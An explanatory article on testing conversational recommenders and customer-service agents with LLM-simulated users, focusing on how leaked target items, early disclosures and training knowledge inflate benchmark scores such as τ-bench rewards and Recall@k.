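# Evaluating Interactive AI Systems with LLM-Simulated Users, and How Leaked Knowledge Distorts the Results

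## How a test with a simulated user works

A *simulated user*, or *simulator*, is a program that plays a person talking to an AI system, called the *evaluated system*. It lets developers measure how well the system serves people without recruiting human testers. Today the simulator is usually a large language model with written instructions describing the person to play and what that person wants. Researchers use simulated users to test conversational recommenders, which suggest films or products over several turns of chat, and customer-service agents, which look up orders and change bookings for customers.

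The simulator usually has facts that the evaluated system must find out by asking. Because the simulator is a language model, it has also learned many things in training that the person it plays would not know. If either kind of knowledge enters the conversation when it should not, the evaluated system gets credit for work it did not do, and its score no longer measures its skill. Researchers call this problem leakage.

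### Why recorded dialogues and human trials fall short

An older way to test a conversational system is to take recorded dialogues between people, stop each one partway, and compare the system's next reply with what the human wrote. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, tested ChatGPT this way and examined its failures. In one dialogue, the user says that they like comedies, and the human in the recording replies with two titles, *Talladega Nights* and *The Hangover*. ChatGPT instead asks whether the user has a favourite comedy or actor. This is a sensible question when so many films fit, but the recording contains no answer to it, and the test counts a miss. Two annotators sorted 100 such failures and classed 36% of the replies as clarifying questions and 11% as chit-chat, so only about half were recommendations.

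A recording captures only one version of a conversation. What a user says next depends on what the system has just asked, so the recording can't show how the user would have answered a different question. Recording more dialogues hardly helps. If a system could ask any of ten questions at each of five turns, there would be 100,000 sequences of questions to cover, and next month's system may ask new ones. Zhang and Balog (2020) note in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* that recordings allow a fair comparison of candidate replies at one turn. However, recordings don't measure whether the conversation as a whole was useful to the user.

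Real people can answer any question, but they are expensive, and taking part in a study changes them. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) explains that a second round of a user study needs new participants, because the first group has learned the task and may be tired of it. Companies can instead watch the users of a live service, at a much larger scale, but then they can't control who takes part or try out a system that isn't ready for customers.

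*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to replace the simulator in a customer-service test with people. The researchers recruited 451 participants in three separate groups, each of which covered all 165 tasks. Each participant had to learn a role, chat with the agent and fill in a survey. The researchers also built an automatic checker to filter out careless role-play, and first labelled 51 conversations by hand to make sure they could trust it. The resulting human data covered only one agent, so a developer who rewrote that agent's instructions the following week would have to recruit again.

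A simulated user is less realistic than a real one, but it lets researchers rerun the test whenever the system changes. Zhang and Balog state that if one system performs worse than another with real users, it should also perform worse with simulated ones. This requirement concerns only the order of the systems, not their scores, so it suits a researcher choosing between two recommenders. A company that wants to know what share of its customers an agent will satisfy also needs accurate scores, but simulated users behave differently from real ones.

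### The four parts, and what each has access to

Besides the evaluated system and the simulator, a test needs an environment and a scorer. The environment is what the evaluated system acts on or searches, such as a database of bookings with tools to change it, or a catalogue of films. The scorer compares the result with an answer key. The test depends on giving each part only the information it should have.

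| Part | What it receives | What the design withholds from it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated system | The conversation, its own instructions, the results of its searches and tool calls | The simulator's instructions, the answer key |
| Simulator | A private description of the user and the user's goal, the conversation | The evaluated system's instructions and tool results; in some designs, the answer key |
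| Environment | Tool calls or search queries | The conversation |
| Scorer | The final result and the answer key | Usually, how the conversation arrived at the result |

*Hidden information* is information that the simulator or the scorer has and the evaluated system must find out or infer. Drawing it out of the user is called *elicitation*. For example, a shopper knows roughly what they want, and a good shop assistant finds out by asking a few questions. A simulated-user test tries to reproduce that situation.

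### A customer-service conversation, turn by turn

The test that Zhou and colleagues ran with people was τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it around two businesses, an online shop and an airline. In each, the agent must follow a written policy and has software tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer.

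In one airline task, the simulator plays a customer named Mia Li. Its instruction, which the agent never receives, gives her user ID and her wishes. She wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and not before 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but would accept one stop, and she wants the cheapest flight that fits. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The instruction also tells the simulator to react to the agent and volunteer nothing it hasn't been asked about.

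A successful conversation on this task runs roughly as follows. The simulator asks for a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for a user ID, then calls a tool that returns Mia Li's profile, including her date of birth, her membership level and the value of each certificate. It asks which date, cabin and departure times suit her, and searches for direct flights. An agent that hadn't asked about times could only discover that these flights leave too early by offering one and being refused. The agent then searches for connections and finds a pair of flights for 255 dollars.

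The conversation then turns to bags, insurance and payment. The simulator asks to use both certificates. The policy allows only one per booking, so the agent has to refuse, and the simulator falls back on its second choice, which is to pay 250 dollars from the larger certificate and 5 dollars by card. The agent must work out from the profile and the policy that Mia Li's membership makes her three bags free. The policy also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything in the database. The simulator agrees, the agent calls the booking tool, and the simulator ends the conversation with a stop signal.

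Now the scorer takes over. The benchmark's designers wrote down in advance which changes to the database a correct agent would make, in this case a single booking with particular flights, bags and payments. The scorer compares the database as the agent left it with the database as it should be. For some tasks it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain facts, such as the amount of a refund that the customer asked about. The *task reward*, the benchmark's automatic score, is the product of these two checks:

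reward = (database correct: 0 or 1) × (required facts stated: 0 or 1)

There is no partial credit. An agent that books the right flights but charges Mia Li for a bag gets 0, the same as an agent that books nothing.

A rule this strict requires an accurate answer key, and the first version of τ-bench did not always have one. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks reports known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A second limitation matters more for leakage, because neither check covers how the agent got its information. If the simulator had recited Mia Li's whole instruction in its first message, the agent could have skipped most of its questions and received the same score of 1.

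The simulator words its replies differently each time a task is run, and an agent may succeed with one wording and fail with another. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. The 8 trials form 28 pairs, and in 15 of those pairs both trials were successes, so pass^2 is about 0.54. The benchmark averages these figures over all tasks.

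*T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the basic arrangement: it pairs a simulated customer, who has a preset goal, with an assistant that calls tools on fixed data. In the original τ-bench, only the agent can access the database, but the later τ²-bench, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), has a telecom domain where the user and agent both have tools, much as a caller to technical support has to check settings on their own phone. The simulator then receives facts during the conversation that were not in its instructions, and the designer has to decide which of these new facts the agent should have to ask for.

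### A film recommender and Recall@k

For a recommender, the environment is a catalogue, and the answer key is one or more *targets*, the items that count as right. Wang and colleagues took their targets from recorded dialogues. In one dialogue, a user asks for a film like *Super Troopers*, and the target is *Police Academy*. ChatGPT was given only that one-sentence request and suggested *Beerfest*, *The Other Guys*, *Hot Fuzz* and other films, but not *Police Academy*.

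In the interactive version of the test, a simulator plays the user. If the recommender asks a question, the simulator replies with information about the target, such as that it is a comedy from the 1980s. If the recommender offers a list, the simulator checks each title and responds favourably or unfavourably. The conversation ends when a list includes a target or the rounds run out.

The usual score is *Recall@k*, the share of targets that appear among the recommender's first *k* suggestions, averaged over conversations. Suppose there are four conversations with one target each. The target is ranked first in one conversation, seventh in another and 23rd in a third, and is missing from the fourth. Recall@1 is then 0.25, Recall@10 is 0.5 and Recall@50 is 0.75. If a conversation has two targets and only one is in the first ten suggestions, that conversation's Recall@10 is 0.5. Like τ-bench's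 reward, Recall@k does not depend on how the target got onto the list. It also gives no credit for a good film that isn't the target, even though many people who liked *Super Troopers* would also like *Hot Fuzz*.

The two tests give the simulator different information. Mia Li's instruction contains her wishes but no flight numbers, so the agent has to use her wishes to find the right flights. In the film test, the simulator has to recognise the target when it appears, so its instructions include the target. The simulator therefore has the correct answer while it talks to the evaluated system.

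### Three forms of leakage

*Leakage* occurs when knowledge enters the conversation, or the simulator's judgements, at a point where the test design excludes it. The same fact can therefore be a leak at turn one and harmless at turn six.

The most obvious case is *target leakage*, where the simulator names the target or narrows the choice to it. If the target is *Police Academy*, a simulator asked what it would like to watch might answer "something like *Police Academy*". It might also leave out the title but ask for the 1984 comedy about misfits who join the police, which still identifies the film. People who build recommender tests have known about this problem for some time, under various names. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) includes "Avoid answer leakage" in its guidelines for the simulator. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender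 Systems* (2026) uses "data leakage" to mean that items from the user's profile appear word for word in the simulator's replies. This overlaps with target leakage but is not identical to it, since a film in someone's viewing history need not be the target.

In *premature disclosure*, the simulator reveals information it is allowed to share, but too early. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date. A real customer, they write, would typically say something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". She would give the other details when asked. If the test is meant to measure whether the agent asks for the right information, a customer who volunteers it removes part of the test.

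In *world-knowledge leakage*, the leaked fact comes from the model's training rather than the simulator's instructions, and the person the simulator plays would not know it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call this "knowledge leakage" and study it in simulated surveys. One of their items is psyllium husk, a plant fibre sold as a food supplement. Someone who has never heard of it can judge it by little more than its name. If a simulator playing that person rates it highly because the model's training data described its benefits, knowledge from training has changed the answer, even if the simulator never mentions fibre or digestion. The definition of leakage therefore covers judgements as well as words. A recommender test has the same weakness whenever the simulator accepts or rejects a suggestion for a user who is not supposed to know the item.

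### From agendas to prompts

Simulated users are older than large language models, and the early ones contained far less information that could leak. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems first wrote them as sets of rules or derived them from recorded dialogues. The agenda-based simulator became the most widely used design, and Zhang and Balog adapted it to film recommendation.

An agenda-based simulator has a goal, made up of constraints (the kind of item the user wants) and requests (what the user would like to be told about it). It also has an agenda, which is a stack of actions the user still means to take, such as stating a need, asking for similar items, noting one down and finishing. At each turn, the program takes the top action from the stack. If the recommender responds suitably, the program moves on to the next action. If not, it puts another action with the same purpose on top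 of the stack and tries again. The conversation ends when the stack is empty. A separate preference model supplies the user's opinions. Zhang and Balog filled it from records of what real people had watched and liked, so that the simulated user would not praise a film at one turn and reject it at another. The program produces sentences from templates with gaps for a genre or a title.

With a program like this, target leakage can occur only if the target is in the program's data and a template has a gap where the title would fit. The program can disclose too much too soon only if a template makes it do so. The designer can find either fault by reading the templates. World-knowledge leakage is practically impossible, because the program has no knowledge beyond its ratings, rules and sentence patterns. Later simulators used neural networks trained on recorded dialogues. Their output was harder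 to predict, and they could pick up habits from the recordings, such as naming a film early, but their knowledge was still mostly limited to those recordings.

Agenda-based simulators had this safety, but they were rigid. *UserSimCRS* (Afzali, Drzewiecki and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for building them, gives the example of a film recommender whose new version understands plot keywords as well as genres. A simulator that mentions only genres will not reveal any difference between the two versions. Somebody first has to extend the simulator, and collect and label a sample of dialogues with the system to train it on, usually between 5 and 50 according to the paper.

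A large language model needs no such preparation. It can reply in ordinary language to questions that no designer foresaw, on nearly any subject. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompted version as drawing the user's next utterance from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far, a description of the user and, optionally, some examples. In an agenda-based simulator, separate components decide what to say, what the user likes and how to phrase it. A prompted language model does all three in a single step, with access to the user's description and everything it learned in training. It can therefore leak knowledge through all three. Because there are no templates to read beforehand, a designer finds out what the simulator gives away by writing the instructions, running conversations and reading the output.

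## Deciding what the simulated user may know

The designer of a prompted simulator decides what goes into its prompt, so the first task in building a test is to list every fact that a test case depends on. For each fact, the designer records which component has it at the start (the simulator, the evaluated system, the environment or the scorer) and what should cause the evaluated system to receive it. Without these details, nobody can tell a leak from an ordinary answer.

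*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to draw up the list. The benchmark tests assistants on simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Each test case has four parts: the assistant's instruction, the starting state of the apps, the scoring rules, and a *user knowledge set*, which holds what only the user knows. The researchers begin with a task that an assistant can complete alone, such as returning the Nike shirt bought on January 15. They shorten the request to "return the shirt I bought last week", make sure the order history contains several shirts, and move the missing detail into the user knowledge set as a question with its answer. Because they removed the detail themselves, they know exactly what the assistant lacks and which question should recover it. However, each modified task took them about six hours to design, build and check.

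### One customer-service case as a table

In one of τ-bench's online-shop tasks, the simulator plays a customer called Mei Davis. The table sorts the facts that Yao and colleagues wrote into the case. The last column is partly a matter of judgement, because their instruction doesn't give a trigger for every fact.

| Fact | Who has it at the start | What should cause it to reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
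| Her name and postcode | Simulator, environment | The agent asks her to identify herself |
| She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions | Simulator | She raises both requests together |
| If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more | Simulator | The agent explains that she must choose |
| She wants to know what each option would save | Simulator | Her instruction leaves the moment open |
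| She is in debt, sad and very brief | Simulator | Her tone may show it, but the agent doesn't need it |
| Order number, item numbers, prices, payment card | Environment | The agent looks them up with its tools |
| The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order | Evaluated system | The agent has it from the start, in its policy |
| The two savings, $54.04 and $41.64 | Scorer | The agent works them out from the prices |
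| The right action is to return the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card | Scorer | The agent works it out from everything above |

The agent may learn the price of the bottle, but only from the database. If the simulator gave the price, the agent could skip a lookup that the test should cover. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out everyday tasks across several online services, avoids this by giving its simulator only details that the agent should ask the user for, such as the new time of a family dinner. The list can be short, since 199 of the benchmark's tasks contain 268 such details, with a median of one per task.

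The simulator can also give too much away by speaking too early. If it opens with "if I can only do one of these, I want the one that saves more", it states the customer's true preference without giving the answer, but it alerts the agent to a conflict between the two requests, which the agent should discover from the policy. Asking too early what each option would save gives a similar hint. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test with shopping and travel tasks, therefore uses different triggers for different kinds of preference. Its simulator reveals some requirements when the agent asks about them directly, but reveals a fallback only after the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable. It never reveals the number that records how well an option satisfies the user.

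### How facts escape the division

The table describes the test the designer intends. In an actual run, a fact can still reach the evaluated system by a route the designer overlooked.

Knowledge leaks most directly through the simulator's own prompt, since anything in it can turn up in a reply. The standard τ-bench prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints, includes rules against giving away the whole instruction at once and against repeating its exact wording. Even with such rules, the facts remain in the model's context. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* considers such rules inadequate for hiding a recommender's target and concludes that the simulator's context must exclude the answer entirely.

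The opening of the conversation can also contain the answer. Some recommender tests begin with a few turns from a recorded dialogue, which the simulator then continues. If a speaker names the target in those turns, no rule in the simulator's prompt can remove it from the conversation. Sample dialogues that show the simulator how to play the user cause the same problem if the evaluated system can read them too. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), Apple's test of tool-using assistants, prevents this by recording which parts of the test can read each message, so that only the simulator can read the sample dialogues.

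Persona and profile text is harder to clean. The simulator in *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* plays someone looking for a particular restaurant, book or item of clothing. Its profile combines a favourable review of the target, a summary of other favourable reviews, and basic attributes such as cuisine and price range. The researchers replace proper nouns in the reviews so that the simulator can't name the target, but an unusual dish or a distinctive view can identify a restaurant just as well. They also keep the review behind each profile out of the recommender's data. Otherwise the simulator might echo a phrase from the review, and the recommender could find the target by matching the words.

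A simulator with its own tools can also learn facts from their results. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated telecom customer a mock phone with 15 functions to read its state and 15 to change it. The prompt can then leave out the phone's state, so the simulator learns that airplane mode is on only by checking. But a language model with full access to the phone might diagnose the fault and report it, which is the agent's job. The researchers therefore limited the tools to output that a person could read and let the simulator use them only when the agent asked. They found errors in 16% of the telecom simulator's conversations, compared with 40% for τ-bench's shop simulator, which has no tools. The two domains differ in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole improvement.

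A simulator can pick up facts from the evaluated system's work even if it has no tools. In *PersonaForge* (2026), the simulator bases each message on the user's hidden profile and on what the evaluated system has done. This lets it correct real mistakes, as a user would, but a designer has to check which of the system's findings the simulated user could plausibly have noticed.

The remaining route is the model's training, the source of world-knowledge leakage. The table is of little help with facts learned this way, because the designer never put them into the test. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) argues that when a simulation lacks human limitations, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is a vague persona, the changing conversation or the model itself. Its simulator plays a school pupil whose knowledge depends on a specific text and a stated stage of development, so researchers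 can at least check what the pupil should know.

### How much a small disclosure is worth

A leak can change the score without naming the target. Suppose a catalogue has 1,024 films, all equally likely to be the target. A recommender that picks ten at random has a 10 in 1,024 chance of including the target, or about 0.01. Suppose also that the films are split evenly across 8 genres and 4 decades, with genre independent of decade. If the simulator says it would like a comedy from the 1980s, only 1,024 / (8 × 4) = 32 films fit, and ten random picks from those include the target with probability 10/32, or about 0.31. Recall@10 has risen about thirtyfold, although the recommender has shown no skill beyond applying two filters.

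The same calculation is simpler in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Identifying one film among 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Naming one of 8 equally sized genres reveals 3 bits, and naming one of 4 equally sized decades reveals 2. That leaves 5 bits, or 32 possible films.

| What the recommender has learned | Bits still missing | Films left | Chance that ten random picks include the target |
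|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Genre | 7 | 128 | 0.08 |
| Genre and decade | 5 | 32 | 0.31 |
| Genre, decade and another fact that fits one film in four | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The phrase "a comedy from the 1980s" thus gives as much information as the answers to five perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. One more fact as informative as the decade would leave eight films, all of which fit on the list. Real catalogues are less evenly divided. A fact that fits a share *p* of the films reveals −log₂ *p* bits, so a genre covering half the catalogue gives 1 bit, while a genre with eight films gives 7. The details that make a request sound like a real person's are often the rare ones, which narrow the choice most.

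A simulated user may still mention a genre. If the recommender asks for the genre and the decade and then suggests ten films, its score of 0.31 fairly reflects the questions it asked. A recommender that asks nothing scores 0.01. But if the simulated user opens with both facts, both recommenders score 0.31, and the test no longer distinguishes the one that asks good questions from the one that asks none.

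Tasks with apps or bookings have no such formula, but a designer can measure the effect directly. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-5.5 under three conditions. It completed 41.8% of the tasks with the normal simulator and 12.8% when the simulator refused to provide any information, which confirms that the assistant needed the hidden facts. It completed 78.1% when the researchers put the whole user knowledge set into its prompt. A simulator that revealed everything in its first message could therefore nearly double the score.

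### Withholding a fact or asking for discretion

A designer who wants to keep a fact out of the simulator's messages can omit it from the prompt, or include it and instruct the simulator not to reveal it. Recommender tests offer intermediate choices, such as giving the simulator only the target item's attributes or only its title.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the user's preferences from the simulator. The benchmark tests whether an assistant for food delivery, local services and travel can learn those preferences from past conversations and orders. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The assistant gets a history that hints at the preferences, and the scorer has a list of conditions that reflect them. The simulator takes its requests from a fixed to-do list. If the assistant asks what the user would like, the simulator gives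 a vague answer such as "whatever" or "you decide". It accepts any recommendation that meets the conditions stated in the request, even one that goes against the user's tastes, and it gives no reason when it rejects one.

In some tasks the assistant also needs a fact that isn't in the history. For example, one user has mentioned that they can drink strong coffee in the morning but not in the afternoon, because they are sensitive to caffeine. Later this user asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th, without giving the time. The assistant has to remember the preference and ask when the meeting is. The simulator has a prepared reply saying the meeting is in the afternoon, so the expected order is a low-caffeine coffee. The simulator can't give away this answer because it is given the meeting time but not the user's caffeine preference.

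Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that any leaked preferences would make their tasks significantly easier. They also gave assistants the true preferences for each task, which shows how much a full leak could raise scores. Scores improved, but the DeepSeek and Claude models still averaged only 52.7 and 51.2 out of 100 because they often failed to apply the preferences. A full leak would therefore inflate scores less on these tasks than in AppWorld-UL, where the assistant reached 78.1%. That could change as assistants get better at using preferences.

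*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does almost the reverse. It tests what an assistant's long-term memory retains about a user, so the user has to reveal things during the conversation. Each of the 50 simulated users has 31 hidden traits, covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how to receive help, and the simulator has the complete list. After 31 conversations, the researchers try to reconstruct the traits from the assistant's memory alone.

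Each conversation should give one of the simulated user's traits a chance to come out, but the user's opening request shouldn't reveal that trait to the assistant. For a user who keeps precise records, asking for help to "keep better track of service calls" is a bad opening because tracking is the trait itself. For a trait that concerns how someone handles serious problems, the user could acceptably open by asking how to deal with a problem bigger than a simple fix. A cautious person and a confident one could both send that message, but their later replies would differ. A second language model checks each request without seeing the user's profile or the trait. It guesses what the request reveals about its sender, and if the guess is too easy, another prompt rewrites the request.

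A request this neutral might never bring out the trait, so Ma and colleagues checked whether this had happened. For three memory systems, they examined every trait that they couldn't recover from the full memory. Of 1,550 traits per system, 43 to 45 had a task that could not have brought them out. In another 41 to 51 cases, the assistant never approached the subject, and in only 3 to 5, the subject came up but the simulator said too little. A language model made these classifications. When people checked whether a conversation had revealed the trait, they agreed with the model in 71 of 86 cases. The counts are therefore approximate, but they give little sign that the neutral openings left the test with too little information.

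ToolSandbox relies on the simulator to withhold facts it has been given. In one task, the user wants to postpone a reminder, and the simulator's prompt contains the reminder's text, "buy a nice rich navy bathing dress", and an instruction not to leak it. This approach can work with enough supervision. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether assistants learn how a user likes to interact, gives the simulator the user's preferences but lets it show them only through its reactions. Software rules and another language model check each message before the assistant receives it, and send back any that fail for rewriting. A later audit of the simulator's messages found no leakage. However, this approach requires extra checks at every turn, which are unnecessary when the simulator doesn't have the facts.

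### When the simulator knows too little

Lu and colleagues gave their simulator the text of the reminder because an earlier version had invented details. That version's prompt contained only the goal, which was to move the next reminder to 5 p.m. the following day. When the assistant asked for more details about the reminder, the simulator replied that it should be about a doctor's appointment, but no such reminder existed. An assistant that acted on this reply would search for the wrong reminder, and the test would record the simulator's mistake as the assistant's failure.

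The researchers then added a section to the prompt that sets out what the simulator does and doesn't know. They read 1,032 conversations for each version. The share in which the simulator invented something fell from 12.4% to 7.75%, and to 6.97% when they also added sample dialogues, including one in which the user replies "I don't have more info". It can therefore be worth giving the simulator a fact it must not reveal, because it may otherwise make one up.

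Under a rule in the τ-bench prompt, if the agent asks for an order number that isn't in the instruction, the simulator should reply that it doesn't remember or have it. Mei Davis's instruction contains no order number, so the agent has to find the order through her name and postcode. This is a fair test because real customers forget order numbers. A customer who couldn't say which of two chairs she wanted to exchange would be much less believable, and the agent couldn't continue.

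Inventing a fact is sometimes harmless. Ma and colleagues instruct their simulator to improvise. If the user has asked for help with a letter and the assistant asks to read it, the simulator writes a short one. This works because their scorer never compares the letter with anything. But in τ-bench, an invented order number could send the agent to the wrong record. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, avoids the problem by giving the simulator extra background that doesn't affect the score, so it can answer consistently if the assistant asks about the circumstances of a request.

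Withholding information from the simulated user can also make good behaviour useless. An assistant in VitaBench 2.0 might ask whether the user would prefer a low-caffeine coffee, only to be told "whatever". A real customer would probably answer, or would at least object if the assistant suggested the wrong coffee. The benchmark can therefore measure how well an assistant infers preferences from past behaviour, but an assistant gains little by asking about them.

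Chen, Trivedi and colleagues allow for sensible questions that they didn't foresee. When the user knowledge set doesn't cover a question, their simulator deflects it with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself", and the scorer doesn't penalise the assistant for asking. In successful runs, between 9% and 20% of the assistants' questions were of this kind. The researchers read 312 of the simulator's replies and judged only 4 wrong.

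Designers can't predict every question an agent will ask, so they need trial runs to decide which facts to give the simulated user. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each τ-bench instruction, ran an agent on it and read the conversation. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the simulator might choose a different one each time, and the final database would no longer match the answer key. They added what was missing and reran the task until they were certain that only one outcome was possible. For the retail tasks, they ran each one more than 40 times and checked every task that the agent rarely or never completed.

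## Simulated users who know the target item

Wang and colleagues' iEvaLM, the interactive version of their film test, was one of the first recommender tests to use a large language model as the simulated user. Its prompt gives the simulator the target's title and the rule "You should never directly tell the target item title". Later researchers found that simulators revealed the title often enough to change the scores, and they built simulators with less information about the target. These newer simulators leak less, but they make it harder to decide what counts as a good recommendation.

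### How iEvaLM works

iEvaLM takes its openings from two collections of dialogues between people. ReDial contains about 10,000 dialogues about films, and OpenDialKG about 13,800 on films, books, sport and music. The simulator and the recommender continue one of these dialogues for up to five rounds.

The simulator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, describes the target whenever it rejects a list and whenever the recommender asks about preferences. A recommender that never asks questions therefore still gets a clue after every wrong list.

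Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which the recommender can only ask for a genre, an actor or a director, or make a recommendation. A template then supplies the matching fact about the target.

ChatGPT's scores rose sharply in both versions. Its Recall@10 on ReDial was 0.174 with the fixed recordings, 0.440 in free conversation and 0.536 with the menu. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was better at interacting than the other recommenders. That may be partly true, but the simulator's answers describe one film, whereas a person would describe their taste in films. The menu's templates can't state the title, so ChatGPT's best score didn't depend on the simulator revealing it. But a genre, a director and an actor can identify a film almost as well, as the 1,024-film catalogue showed.

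The researchers also had five annotators take the simulator's place in 100 ReDial dialogues with the same four recommenders. The recommenders ranked in the same order, and ChatGPT's Recall@10 was 0.56 with the annotators and 0.46 with the simulator. However, the annotators had received the same instructions as the simulator, including the target item. The comparison suggests that the simulator plays its assigned role much as a person would, but it can't reveal a problem with the role itself, since someone with no film in mind might talk quite differently.

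### Two ways for the title to get out

Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) reran iEvaLM in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* to measure how much leaked titles affected the results. They used ReDial and the film dialogues from OpenDialKG, and kept iEvaLM's five-turn limit. They tested four recommenders: KBRD, which draws on a database of linked facts about films; BARCOR and UniCRS, which build on smaller language models; and ChatGPT.

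In some conversations, the recorded opening already named the target. The instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT allow it to list films already mentioned in the dialogue, so ChatGPT could succeed by repeating the title. In other conversations, the simulator named the target itself, despite a rule against doing so in its prompt.

The researchers then recalculated the scores without the conversations that succeeded because of a leaked title. The table gives Recall@1 for the two strongest recommenders.

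| Recommender and dataset | All conversations | Without leaks in the opening | Without leaks by the simulator | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ReDial | 0.220 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.044 |
| UniCRS, ReDial | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| ChatGPT, OpenDialKG | 0.425 | 0.243 | 0.432 | 0.127 |
| UniCRS, OpenDialKG | 0.280 | 0.189 | 0.276 | 0.167 |

The simulator's own messages caused more of the distortion on ReDial, while the recorded openings caused more of it on OpenDialKG. Fixing only the simulator's prompt would therefore leave most of the OpenDialKG problem in place.

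Zhu and colleagues also counted how many turns each successful conversation took. On both datasets, a very high share of these conversations succeeded on the recommender's first turn, before the simulator had given any feedback. The recommenders asked few questions and mostly made recommendations. Zhu and colleagues concluded that success depended more on the recorded opening than on the simulator's replies.

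The turn counts alone can't prove this, because a conversation ends as soon as the recommender finds the target. Easy cases finish on the first turn, so only hard ones remain for later turns. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Recall@10 on ReDial climbed steeply between the first and third rounds of free conversation, so the replies did help. Some of that help probably came from the target's title itself. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the leaked successes, the share of successes in rounds two to five dropped markedly.

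### What excluding leaked successes does to a score

ChatGPT's score on OpenDialKG falls from 0.425 to 0.127 when successful conversations with leakage are removed. This suggests that leakage produced most of its successes, but the method exaggerates the fall because it keeps failed conversations with leakage.

Suppose a test has 100 dialogues. The title leaks in 40 of them, and the recommender succeeds in 30 of those. It also succeeds in 30 of the 60 dialogues without a leak. The raw success rate is 0.60, and the rate without a leak is 30/60, or 0.50. If the researcher removes only the 30 leaked successes, 70 dialogues remain, including the 10 leaked failures, and the estimate is 30/70, or 0.43.

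This method would make a leak look harmful even if it had no effect. If the recommender succeeded in 20 of the 40 leaked dialogues and 30 of the 60 others, its success rate would be 0.50 in both groups. Removing the 20 leaked successes would still lower the estimate to 30/80, or 0.375.

If ChatGPT's OpenDialKG figures follow this rule exactly, about 34% of its conversations were successes with a leak and about 8% were successes without one. The success rate without leakage depends on how many conversations had a leak but still failed. If there were none, 0.127 is correct. If they made up another 20% of the total, the rate is 0.18, still far below 0.425. The leaks therefore clearly mattered, although the exact size of their effect is uncertain.

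The published figures don't quite follow the rule, though. Removing full successes can only lower a success rate, yet 6 of the 72 adjusted scores went up. For example, ChatGPT's Recall@50 on ReDial rose from 0.816 to 0.833 when the researchers excluded leaks in the opening. The calculation must therefore have dropped some conversations that scored below the average. These may have been dialogues where the recommender found only one of several targets, or the researchers may have removed some leaked failures too. The paper doesn't report how many conversations each rate is based on, so readers can't correct the bias themselves.

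Leaks may also change how the recommenders rank. Zhu and colleagues report that, on some measures but not others, KBRD beats BARCOR when leaks are included but comes last of the four when they are excluded.

| Dataset and measure | KBRD, all | BARCOR, all | KBRD, leaks excluded | BARCOR, leaks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial, Recall@1 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| ReDial, Recall@10 | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.143 | 0.187 |
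| ReDial, Recall@50 | 0.575 | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.430 |
| OpenDialKG, Recall@1 | 0.269 | 0.273 | 0.086 | 0.198 |
| OpenDialKG, Recall@10 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.227 | 0.301 |
| OpenDialKG, Recall@50 | 0.603 | 0.540 | 0.367 | 0.369 |

BARCOR overtakes KBRD in four of the six rows, most clearly in the two for Recall@10. In one of the four, KBRD's original lead was only 0.001, and in another, BARCOR's final lead is only 0.002. In the remaining two rows, KBRD keeps its lead on ReDial's Recall@50, and BARCOR was already ahead on OpenDialKG's Recall@1.

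ChatGPT's adjusted Recall@1 on OpenDialKG is 0.127, below BARCOR's 0.198 and UniCRS's 0.167, although Zhu and colleagues write that ChatGPT remains the best of the four.

The exclusion method makes all these comparisons harder to trust because it removes leaked dialogues only when the recommender succeeds, so each recommender is scored on a different set. For example, suppose two recommenders both succeed in 30 of the 60 dialogues without a leak. In the 40 dialogues with a leak, the first copies the leaked title and always succeeds, while the second never repeats a film and always fails. After exclusion, the first scores 30/60 and the second 30/100, although they are equally good when nothing leaks. Dropping the same dialogues for every recommender, whether or not it succeeded, solves this problem for leaks in the recorded opening.

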